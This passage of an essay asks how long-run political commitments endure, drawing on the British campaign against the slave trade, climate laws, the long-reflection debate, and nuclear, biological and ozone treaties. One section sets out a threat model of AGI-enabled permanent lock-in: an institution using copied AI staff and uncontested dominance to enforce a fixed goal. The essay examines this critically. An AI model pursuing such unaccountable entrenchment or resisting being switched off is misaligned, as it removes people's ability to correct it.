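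In 1999 the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost about 1.8 percent of its national income per year from 1807 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. They wanted to know why a country would keep paying so much to benefit foreigners. They concluded that most of the campaigners were Protestants, many from churches outside the official Church of England, who thought that slavery was a national sin and that God would punish their own country for it. Most were not moved by a belief that all humanity was one community. These voters were a minority, but Parliament was closely divided for much of the period, and governments needed their support. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting bargains "saintly logrolls", a logroll being a deal in which politicians trade votes.

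On this account, the campaign lasted because religious communities kept the commitment alive for two generations and party politics turned it into a policy that didn't depend on most voters feeling strongly about it. In 1850, a motion that would have led to the withdrawal of the African squadron failed by 232 votes to 154, after the prime minister, Lord John Russell, made clear he would resign if it passed.

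Historians have disputed Britain's motives for abolishing the slave trade. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against the trade when its sugar colonies were in decline and it had less to lose. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were still thriving in 1807, and most historians now think that abolition went against Britain's immediate economic interest. But Britain did gain from the campaign against the trade, which gave its navy a reason to search foreign ships and helped extend British power in West Africa, where Britain attacked Lagos in 1851 and annexed it in 1861.

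The 1.8 percent figure also includes lost business and higher sugar prices, not just money the government chose to spend, so it depends on guesses about what would have happened if Britain had kept trading in slaves. Paying more for sugar without knowing why doesn't show how much someone cares about abolition. When the price became a political issue in 1846, Parliament began to remove the extra duty on foreign sugar, including sugar grown by slaves in Brazil and Cuba, while the navy was still chasing the ships that carried slaves there.

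Historians also disagree about how much the British navy achieved. About a quarter of all Africans carried across the Atlantic on slave ships left after 1807. Brazil was the largest market until 1850, when British warships entered its harbours and seized slave ships. Brazil passed a new ban within months and this time enforced it. Arrivals fell from around 50,000 people a year to under 1,000 in 1852. Leslie Bethell's history of the episode gives most of the credit to British pressure. Jeffrey Needell puts more weight on Brazilian politics, including a government that was strong enough to act and feared slave revolts. Even if Bethell is right, a powerful country was coercing a weaker one, so the episode doesn't show how equals could enforce a rule on each other.

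### Rules on paper and rules in force

Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1831, but officials largely ignored the law, and traders landed more than half a million people in the next two decades. Brazilians still describe something that exists only for show as "for the English to see", a phrase they often trace to that law. Counting the ban's duration from 1831 therefore includes 19 years in which it did almost nothing.

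| Commitment | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's ban on importing slaves | From 1831 | Widely ignored until 1850 |
| Britain's ban on slave trading | From 1807 | Open British trading largely ended after 1811 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001 to 2010 | No commissioner after 2006 |
| UK Climate Change Act | From 2008 | Emissions within the limits to 2022, partly for other reasons |

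Researchers overstate how long a constitution lasted when they count it as surviving until it is repealed, even if it stopped working in practice earlier. Elkins and colleagues concede that their own definition may do this. Researchers can also make the opposite error, because people who have come to believe in a rule may keep following it after it loses its legal force.

Commitments that survived are also much easier to find than those that failed. Historians have written many books about the campaign against the slave trade, but few people remember the planning unit that New Zealand abolished after a year. The communes that folded early likewise left fewer records. Ginsburg and Melton list the 14 national constitutions that have lasted a century, and nine of them belonged to monarchies. That list alone can't show whether monarchy helps constitutions last, because it leaves out the monarchies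 whose constitutions failed. Of the 37 constitutions that countries wrote between 1789 and 1814, only the American and the Norwegian survive.

### A comparison that could separate the mechanisms

We can't tell from these cases which mechanism contributed most to making the commitments last, because each commitment had several kinds of support at once. To find out, researchers would need to compare commitments that began with similar public support but had different means of enforcement, and follow all of them from the start, including the ones that failed.

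The history of the slave trade comes close to a natural test of whether enforcement matters more than persuasion. Under treaties of 1815 and 1817, the British navy could stop Portuguese slave ships north of the equator but generally not south of it. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize them in the south as well. British opinion and Portuguese attitudes were the same for both stretches of coast, so if enforcement mattered most, the southern trade should have fallen relative to the northern trade after 1839. Historians could check this using records of tens of thousands of voyages, but they would have to allow for traders who had moved south to avoid the patrols and for the growing demand for slaves in Brazil, which bought mainly from the south.

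Climate laws could provide a larger test. Dozens of countries now have one, some with independent advisers, some with duties that courts can review, and some with little more than a target. Researchers could record how strongly the public and each party supported the law when it passed, then wait for elections that bring its opponents to power. If laws with court review kept emissions on course after such elections and equally popular laws without it did not, enforcement would be the likely reason. If both kinds lasted only where unions, companies or campaigners depended on them, Chilton and Versteeg's explanation would be more plausible. Britain may provide one of the first results, since its next general election is due by August 2029.

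## Whether a long-run goal should be open to revision

At that election, British voters will be free to choose a government that repeals the Climate Change Act. People who want long-run goals to last disagree about whether later voters should have that freedom.

### Why put a goal beyond change

A later parliament can restore a tax that was abolished by mistake, but it cannot recall an engineered pathogen after its release. As with the Climate Change Act, the risk that a ban will be repealed builds up with each election. If each new parliament has a 5 percent chance of wanting to repeal a sound ban, the chance that at least one of ten will want to is about 40 percent.

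Later majorities may be desperate, or believe a false report that a rival has already broken the ban. People who expect to be tempted sometimes bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could listen to the Sirens safely. The political theorist Jon Elster popularized this comparison for constitutions in 1979. By 2000 he had come to think it often misleads, because people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind others.

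People also invest in a commitment only if they expect it to hold. Converting a laboratory to safer work might cost a company 100 units and earn it an extra 8 a year for 20 years, as long as the ban lasts. If the ban is certain to last, the company gets back 160. If there is a 10 percent chance of repeal each year, it can expect only about 63, less than the conversion costs, so it keeps its old equipment.

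A promise may not calm an enemy if its maker can withdraw it. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), describe a model by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson in which a rich elite faces a revolt. The elite offers to share its wealth, but the poor expect it to take the money back once the danger passes, so they revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem, because voting rights are much harder to withdraw than a payment. The elite then fixes who decides the tax rate but leaves the rate itself open to change.

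### Why keep it open

The founders may be wrong, even when they believe they are preventing a catastrophe. In March 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant.

People not yet born haven't consented to the goals that earlier people set for them. This objection is weaker when the goal is to prevent a disaster, since they haven't consented to the disaster either, which would restrict them far more than a law would.

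The danger that someone could seize the enforcing body is harder to answer. Bostrom's warning that a worse government could inherit a surveillance system applies to any body strong enough to hold everyone to a goal for a century. Features such as independence from elections and control of its own police protect the body from careless voters, but they would also protect whoever captured it.

### Jefferson and Madison

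Thomas Jefferson and James Madison argued about this in letters when the American constitution was new. Jefferson wrote from Paris in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living." Usufruct is a right to use property without owning it or ruining it. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. By coincidence, about half of national constitutions have lasted 19 years or less.

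Jefferson anticipated the reply that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He thought that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal in practice, so the survival of an old law doesn't show that the living want it.

Madison answered in February 1790 that a government which expired regularly would lose the respect people give to old institutions. Each renewal would stir up factions and might leave the country with no government. He also expected property to lose value as the laws protecting it neared expiry. Madison pointed out, too, that earlier generations sometimes act on behalf of later ones. A generation that borrows to repel an invasion can fairly leave part of the debt to descendants who would otherwise have lived under the invader.

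Madison argued that people who live under a law without objecting have tacitly agreed to it. Otherwise, he reasoned, everyone who came of age would have to approve every existing law, including the rule that a majority decides. But silence is weak evidence of consent when objecting can't change anything, so his argument depends on people having a workable way to repeal laws.

Jefferson's principle also restricts the living more than he emphasised. Someone who holds a farm in usufruct may eat the crops but may not poison the soil. A ban on releasing engineered pathogens would therefore fit his principle well, although he would have wanted each generation to pass it again.

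### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first reach existential security, meaning that the risk of destroying its long-term potential is low and stays low. It should then hold a "long reflection" on what it ultimately wants, and be confident of the broad answer before taking irreversible steps such as redesigning human biology. Ord compares this process to designing a constitution for humanity.

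The pause could be very long. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which mentions "perhaps tens of thousands of years." The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that it might take a million years.

Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in a 2021 blog post, *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. He argues that irreversible change is a normal part of life. Many people make similar small choices, and within a few decades their combined effect is too hard to undo. The car, for example, reshaped cities though nobody decided that it should. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require much stronger global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks this coordination would amount to "world government."

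He also fears that the pause would never end, which would close off the options it was supposed to keep open for humanity. People who grew up in an unchanging society devoted to discussing values might come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt.

Ord does want to limit central power. In a passage Hanson quotes, Ord guesses that the world could best achieve security with the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. But this answers only part of Hanson's objection, which is mainly about the power needed for the reflection that follows security.

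Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity might have to set up a global government to become safe, but would want to reflect before making such a momentous decision. *Long reflection*, a reference page on the EA Forum, draws the implication that if reducing risk always means giving up some options, it may not make sense to plan for safety first and reflection second.

Defenders have several replies. One participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, would allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those irreversible even in principle. Another responds that with enough effort and coordination, people could perhaps reverse anything short of extinction. If so, the rule would need much less government than Hanson fears, but it would also permit a worldwide tyranny that people could overthrow only with terrible losses.

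Other participants defend the pause by arguing that even a permanent one would be better than a future in which AI destroys humanity. But in Ord's plan the reflection begins only after humanity has dealt with such threats, so it would not prevent them. Participants also point out that societies changed very little for most of human history and that many people still dislike change. This makes a pause seem more achievable, but it also supports Hanson's worry that people would never end it.

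AI might shorten the pause. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay that defends a version of Ord's idea, suggests that AI could achieve more moral progress in a few years than unaided people could in a thousand. It says that Ord never meant his idea as an exact plan. As a reason to wait, it adds that if people had settled space a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them.

A reader of the essay objects that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against experience. If each step in an argument is 95 percent reliable, a 30-step argument has only a 21 percent chance of being sound throughout. A faster thinker with the same error rate has the same odds. *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes people's readiness to accept partial solutions to AI safety as a weakness that even AI assistance may not easily fix.

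Goldstein and Salib doubt that a free society could maintain the pause. An economy growing by 3 percent a year would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years and would have changed radically, so a government would have to block even modest growth. Even if AI did the reflecting in an hour, people would still have to decide what to do with its conclusions. Forcing everyone to follow them would be illiberal, and if the AI had to persuade voters like anyone else, its conclusions might have little effect.

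Hanson accepts that the world might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to allow more thought before especially important steps. A temporary ban on one irreversible technology is much less than Ord proposed, but both could support it.

### How AI could make a goal permanent

Ord's reflection is supposed to end with a choice, and AI might be able to enforce that choice forever. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can. They don't argue that anybody will or should use it this way.

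Past regimes lost their goals because rulers died, successors disagreed with them, officials disobeyed, or rivals conquered them. Finnveden and colleagues explain how AGI could remove each of these causes.

An institution would first have to remember its goal exactly. Computers can keep many copies of a record, compare them regularly and correct any that differ. Suppose each copy of a character has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damage each year, and the computers restore whatever most copies show. The yearly chance of losing that character is then about 1 in 330,000 with three copies and about 1 in 2 quadrillion with eleven. The institution could also store AI systems, or even detailed simulations of the founders' minds, and consult them about cases the founders never imagined.

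The institution would then need staff who pursue the goal. AI systems could do the work of officials, soldiers and police without ageing or retiring. If their aims drifted, the institution could restore them from earlier copies, and it could have other systems check important decisions. Finally, it would have to survive attacks and natural disasters. It could spread its computers widely, but Finnveden and colleagues also assume that it has uncontested economic and military dominance.

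Such an institution could keep a pathogen ban in force long after everyone had forgotten the reason for it. Unlike the top officials in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, it wouldn't depend on public cooperation. But it would keep a mistaken policy in place for just as long.

The argument depends on people learning to build AGI that reliably pursues the goals they intend. If they got this slightly wrong, the institution would keep the wrong goal. Copying gives little protection against this, because the calculation above assumes that errors are independent. Systems with the same design may all misinterpret the goal in the same way, and a majority vote among them would confirm the error.

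Holden Karnofsky relied partly on lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he admits that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy."

Goldstein and Salib focus on the assumption of dominance. No institution has ever dominated the world in this sense, and they ask why a wide range of groups would agree to create one that could never change. Groups that want to bargain already have contracts, elections and laws, which vary in how long and how strongly they bind. It isn't clear why these groups would prefer a permanent bargain.

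This is a good reply to the idea that the world would agree to a permanent institution. It is less reassuring about a small group that takes power without asking. We also can't learn much from history about a technology that would remove the usual reasons empires fall. Goldstein and Salib answer that elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist to stop anyone from becoming dominant, but those protections would have to survive the arrival of AGI.

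### Markets and elections as a guide

Goldstein and Salib argue more broadly that markets under democratic government are the best guide to the far future because they don't require anyone to know the destination. Prices reflect what people want, including things they couldn't explain to a planner. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove the government, even if they can't recognise the best policy. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in future, because policy will be more uncertain and a long-lived dictator could entrench bad policies for longer.

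They use an invented example to argue against seizing power for a good cause. A small group of well-meaning people might have a 20 percent chance of taking over and creating a society worth half of the best possible outcome. The expected value of trying is 0.2 × 50 = 10 percent of the best outcome, compared with 45 percent for a liberal society that is certain to succeed. They chose these numbers to make a point about aiming for a threshold. The example may overrate the takeover attempt, since it values failure at zero, and a failed coup could leave a tyranny that is worse than that.

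Removing a government after things go badly works only if people survive the mistake. Ord, in another passage quoted by Hanson, says that trial and error "doesn't work at all" for existential risks, and Goldstein and Salib's argument from error correction doesn't resolve this problem. Markets have a similar weakness. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that prices reflect the wishes of people alive today, who usually care little about the distant future. They hope that much longer lives will give people a selfish reason to care, but a ban on engineered pathogens is needed sooner than that.

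Goldstein and Salib themselves don't leave everything open to revision. If AI systems could vote, someone might manufacture millions of voters who share his opinions, so the two consider capping AI's share of the vote or limiting how fast AI systems can reproduce. They think many such rules would need constitutional protection from ordinary majorities.

### Choosing what to lock in, and when

A society may be unable to keep every decision open to revision. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) suggests that this century could settle some matters for a very long time, including who controls AGI, what rights digital beings have, and who owns resources in space. It argues that people can still influence the outcome by changing when a decision becomes permanent or by improving the decision itself. For example, governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space, or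 write major treaties that lapse unless renewed. They could also prevent any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI.

MacAskill and Assadi use an imaginary world government to show why preventing extinction shouldn't always come first. Advanced bioweapons create a 1 percent risk of extinction this century, and a strong world government would remove it. But the government would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would permanently make the future 5 percent less valuable. If a future without it is worth 100, the effect of creating it is

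(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4

where the first part is the gain from a better chance of survival and the second is the loss from a worse future.

The result depends on the danger lasting only one century. If the same 1 percent risk returned every century, the chance of surviving six centuries would be about 94 percent. The world government would then be the better choice unless people found another way to reduce the risk. They might well find one, which is a reason to try a temporary arrangement before a permanent one.

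Even a campaign for better reflection needs some lock-in. *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk* points out that if nothing ever becomes permanent, later people will probably undo whatever the campaign achieves. Someone who wants humanity to keep thinking for centuries must therefore protect at least its freedom to keep thinking.

### Goals, prohibitions and procedures

A society could make a goal permanent, such as Hanson's goal of a million people living in space. It could instead permanently prohibit something, such as releasing engineered pathogens, or make permanent only the procedure by which later people change their goals and prohibitions.

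The arguments for permanence only weakly support locking in a goal like Hanson's. If one generation neglects space travel, the next can usually resume it. Founders would have to be right about what is worth pursuing in conditions they can't foresee. And because almost any activity could help or hinder the goal, its enforcers would have an excuse to control almost anything.

The case for a narrow ban on acts that can't be undone is much stronger than the case for a fixed long-run goal. People who disagree about nearly everything else can obey such a ban and still pursue their own goals. Mistakes are also easier to correct, since a later generation can lift a ban that was too strict but can't reverse the release of a pathogen. But a ban can itself cause irreversible harm, for example if it blocks a vaccine and people die in a natural pandemic as a result. It should therefore be hard, but not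 impossible, to repeal.

Sweden's procedure for amending its constitution shows how a country might keep a long-run goal open to revision but hard to abandon. Parliament has to pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between. If a sound ban could be repealed only this way, and each parliament had a 5 percent chance of wanting to repeal it, the chance of repeal over ten parliaments would fall from 40 percent to about 2 percent. If the ban were mistaken and each parliament had an 80 percent chance of recognizing the mistake, repeal would take an average of 2.8 parliaments instead of 1.25. The protection would be weaker in practice, because a war or a false belief can easily outlast an election and influence both parliaments.

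Keeping a goal open to revision requires making some rules permanent, since a majority that can abolish elections can prevent later majorities from correcting it. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abandon democracy or human dignity, although its last article allows the German people to replace the whole document by free decision. But protecting democratic procedure isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe, because under ordinary majority rule a parliament could lift a pathogen ban in an afternoon while following every step correctly.

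Jefferson's expiry dates suit the powers that enforce a pathogen ban better than the ban itself. If the ban lapsed every 19 years, anyone able to delay a vote could end it, so it should continue until people repeal it. The powers that enforce it are more dangerous to leave in place, so they should lapse unless people renew them. That would rule out an AI enforcer that nobody could switch off, even if its only task were to enforce the ban. Britain treats its army in a similar way. Since 1689 the government has needed Parliament's consent to keep one in peacetime, and Parliament still has to renew the law governing the armed forces every five years.

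## How nuclear, biological and ozone agreements were kept or broken

Parliament can disband the British army by refusing to renew it, but no parliament has that power over governments that sign a treaty. Governments that agree to give up a dangerous technology therefore need another way to detect cheating and respond to it. They have tried several for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals, and scientists have made their own promises about genetic engineering. The ozone agreement has come close to complete success, while the ban on biological weapons didn't stop a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff.

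### Counting plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is an unequal bargain. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 kept their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire any, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology.

Members without weapons also have to accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are a long-running example of verification, meaning checks by outsiders that a party is doing what it promised. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by counting fuel rods, taking samples and comparing the results with the operator's records. They also leave cameras and seals behind so they can tell later whether anyone has moved anything. The aim is to notice if enough material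 for a bomb goes missing (8 kilograms for plutonium, by the IAEA's figure) before the country can make a weapon from it.

Inspectors also need the cameras and seals because counting is imprecise. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the margin of error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. A worse problem was that inspectors used to look mainly at what a country had declared. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre while staff in other buildings there worked on uranium for a bomb. The world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

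Detecting a violation is not enough to stop it. In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Other governments never agreed on a response strong enough to make it comply, and it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In the compliance condition, the probability of detection (p) was high, but the penalty (F) was too low.

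### Threats that worked before anyone carried them out

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Today nine countries have them. The political scientist Nicholas Miller gives much of the credit to the United States, which passed laws in the 1970s that cut off aid to countries seeking the bomb.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that counting only the cases where the United States imposed sanctions leaves out the countries that the threat deterred. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, report his finding that sanctions ended a weapons programme already under way in only 3 of 22 cases. Such a count can miss most of the effect of sanctions. Suppose 20 countries would like a bomb. Fifteen depend on American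 trade and troops, foresee the sanctions, and never start. The other five have little to lose and start anyway, and sanctions stop none of them. A count of imposed sanctions would show no successes in five attempts, although the threat deterred 15 of the 20 countries.

According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the decades that followed. In his data, which cover 1950 to 2000, the countries that pursued the bomb from the late 1970s on were isolated and had little to lose. South Korea and Taiwan both had programmes despite depending heavily on the United States, but they had started them before the American threat was credible, and they gave them up under pressure.

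One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, suggests that the creation of the NPT in 1970 may explain some of what Miller attributes to American law. Julia Macdonald points out that the main exporters of nuclear equipment also began to restrict sales in the mid-1970s. Andrew Coe emphasises Soviet help, arguing that if the United States had let its allies get nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own. Both would then have lost influence, so they preferred to stop everyone.

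Miller's best answer is that the change depended on how much a country needed the United States, since a general shortage of equipment would have affected isolated countries too. But he also thinks dependent countries are more receptive to norms that the United States promotes, so American officials may have persuaded some of them to give up the bomb. Bell (2023) says the United States coerced or persuaded West Germany, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes, and it is hard to separate coercion from persuasion.

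The enforcer also has other priorities. The United States went easy on Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

A country with nuclear power reactors knows more about building a bomb, but a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that it is also easier to watch and more vulnerable to sanctions, which helps enforcement. Countries that sought the bomb under cover of a nuclear energy programme have not been significantly more likely to get it than those that worked in secret.

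Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, notes that a new nuclear power has appeared every seven years on average, but none has appeared in over 15 years. He still worries that sanctions are losing their force, because countries have learned to protect their economies and doubt that Washington will keep its side of a deal. Washington left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after three years. A penalty deters only to the extent that compliance avoids it. If a government expects to suffer 100 units of harm for building a bomb and 60 even if it doesn't, only the difference of 40 deters it. Miller (2019) therefore recommends that sanctions relief be prompt and meaningful once a country makes a deal.

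Iran restricted the IAEA's access after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, so an attempt to uphold the rule by force made verification harder. In May 2026 the 191 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their five-yearly review without an agreed document for the third time running (Việt Nam News, *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes*, 2026). Goodman blames a deadlock over Iran (*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). Negotiators had already dropped a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and a call for talks to replace New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). In November, Khotcholava still found members divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful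 uses of nuclear technology (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026). The treaty remains in force, but the countries it restrains have less reason to consider it fair.

### Whether a taboo restrained the bomb's owners

Countries with nuclear weapons haven't used them in war since 1945, and sanctions can't explain why. The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear that the victim would strike back with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, objects that the United States also held back when its enemies had no such weapons. The conventional bombs it dropped on Vietnam had the combined explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs, yet it lost the war without using nuclear weapons. Britain in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan showed the same restraint. Tannenwald thinks a taboo, a shared belief that using these weapons first is wrong, is a necessary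 part of the explanation, though not all of it.

Her best evidence comes from people who disliked the taboo. In 1953 President Eisenhower wanted to treat atomic bombs as ordinary weapons in Korea, and agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" would have to be destroyed. Dulles complained that world opinion made the bomb unusable. They were talking to their own advisers, so they were unlikely to have been bluffing. But their government also approved a plan for atomic strikes on China if peace talks failed. The talks succeeded, so it is unclear whether the constraint these leaders felt would have prevented the strikes.

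By the 1960s some officials had come to share the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said later that using them in Vietnam was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. A weapons scientist who recommended small nuclear weapons found that his audience opposed any nuclear explosion in war, even one designed to have only conventional effects on the target. President Nixon did not share the taboo. In 1969 his staff prepared a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes, but he cancelled it after huge protests against the war. Persuasion had changed what McNamara valued, whereas Nixon held back because of what other people would do to him if he ignored their values.

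Critics have other explanations besides fear of retaliation. Generals disagreed about whether Korea had suitable targets, a nuclear attack on North Vietnam might have brought China into the war, and any use of nuclear weapons would have made it easier for other countries to use them. By the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could win without them. Tannenwald replies that the taboo partly shaped these considerations, for example because American leaders had put less effort into weapons they were reluctant to use. That is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to test, because almost any practical reason for restraint could then count as an effect of the taboo.

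In her later article *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald attributes the taboo against using nuclear weapons to a worldwide grassroots movement as well as Cold War politics. Persuasion by people without power therefore seems to have mattered, though official American policy long resisted it. But the public may be less committed to the taboo than the movement was. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment in which Americans imagined a war with Iran where a nuclear strike on a city would kill 100,000 civilians but avoid an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 percent said they would approve of the strike.

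Eighty-one years without nuclear war don't show how strong the restraint is, since even with a 1 percent risk each year, there would be about a 44 percent chance of going that long without one.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons, but the treaty created no body to inspect them. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto any action.

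The Soviet Union was one of the sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, but within about two years of signing, it set up a network of institutes called Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drugs industry and secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people.

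In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Matthew Meselson and his colleagues could investigate on the spot only after President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day, and that animals had died in villages further along the same line. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme from the inside, which nobody had detected through the Biological Weapons Convention.

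The secret Soviet biological weapons program is strong evidence that a signed treaty and an international norm can't restrain a government that believes it can cheat undetected. It also counts against relying on scientists' consciences, since thousands of trained biologists worked on the weapons and very few told anyone outside. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 was a trick. Inspections on both sides might have corrected that belief, so the lack of verification may have given the Soviet Union a motive to cheat as well as the opportunity.

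Inspectors might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme. They missed a good deal in Iraq, and germs are harder to track than plutonium. Bacteria that double every half hour can multiply a millionfold in ten hours if they have enough food, so inspectors can learn little about what a laboratory could produce next week by counting what is in its freezer. The same tanks can make vaccines. The Soviet case does not show that the norm against these weapons was useless. The United States and Britain gave up theirs, most countries never sought any, and the Soviet Union worked hard to hide its programme. These facts may owe as much to the weapons' drawbacks as to the norm, since germs are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the attacker's own troops.

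Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections wouldn't catch cheats but would expose commercial and defence secrets. In 2022 members set up a working group to look at verification again, and in September 2025 President Trump promised an American-led effort to enforce the convention. The convention still has no inspectors and only a handful of permanent staff.

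### The ozone agreement and the emissions nobody reported

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and they later replaced the cuts with a ban, which has applied worldwide since 2010.

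The Montreal Protocol penalised countries for staying outside it. From 1990 members stopped importing CFCs from non-members. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each country that joined shrank the market left to outsiders. The economist Scott Barrett thinks this threat explains much of the protocol's success, though members hardly ever had to carry it out. Counting the penalties imposed would therefore miss most of the effect, as it would with the sanctions Miller studied.

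Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, a fund to pay for the change. If converting a refrigerator factory cost $2 million more than carrying on as before, the fund could pay the $2 million. China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed to set it up. These payments, which are neither persuasion nor punishment, reduce b, what a country gains by breaking the rule, so a smaller penalty is enough. When Russia failed to meet its 1996 deadline, other members restricted its CFC exports and donors paid it to close its CFC factories, which it did by the end of 2000.

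Reported production of CFC-11, the CFC used in foam, had been close to zero since 2006, but the air contained more of it than the reported production could explain. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used measurements from remote stations to show that the decline in its concentration had slowed by about half after 2012.

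Scientists can detect extra CFC-11 emissions by measuring how fast the amount in the atmosphere falls. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and natural processes remove about 2 percent a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If old foam and refrigerators release 55,000 tonnes a year, the total should fall by 45,000. If it falls by only 32,000, someone must be releasing another 13,000 tonnes.

That was also Montzka and colleagues' estimate of the increase, give or take 5,000 tonnes a year. Rigby, one of the team, puts it at about 10,000 tonnes in a blog post, *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*. Changes in air circulation could have accounted for up to half of the apparent increase. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. An outside expert quoted by Associated Press (2018) called it "rogue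 production".

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 a team that included Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The rest may have come from places with no monitoring station downwind.

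China inspected factories and punished offenders. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, close to the level before the increase. Nobody imposed trade sanctions on China. Scientists made the breach public and the Chinese government enforced the rules, which is roughly what the managerial school of treaty scholars would recommend. China had good reasons to act, since the factories were breaking Chinese law and the country gained little from them.

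The six-year delay in noticing the emissions also did little harm to the ozone layer. EFCTC, a trade body for makers of related chemicals, estimated that the extra emissions added about 1 percent to the chlorine in the upper atmosphere. Much of the illegal CFC-11 is still in foam and will leak out over decades, but it will delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. Every UN member has now joined the protocol, and a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

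### From Asilomar to the gene-edited children

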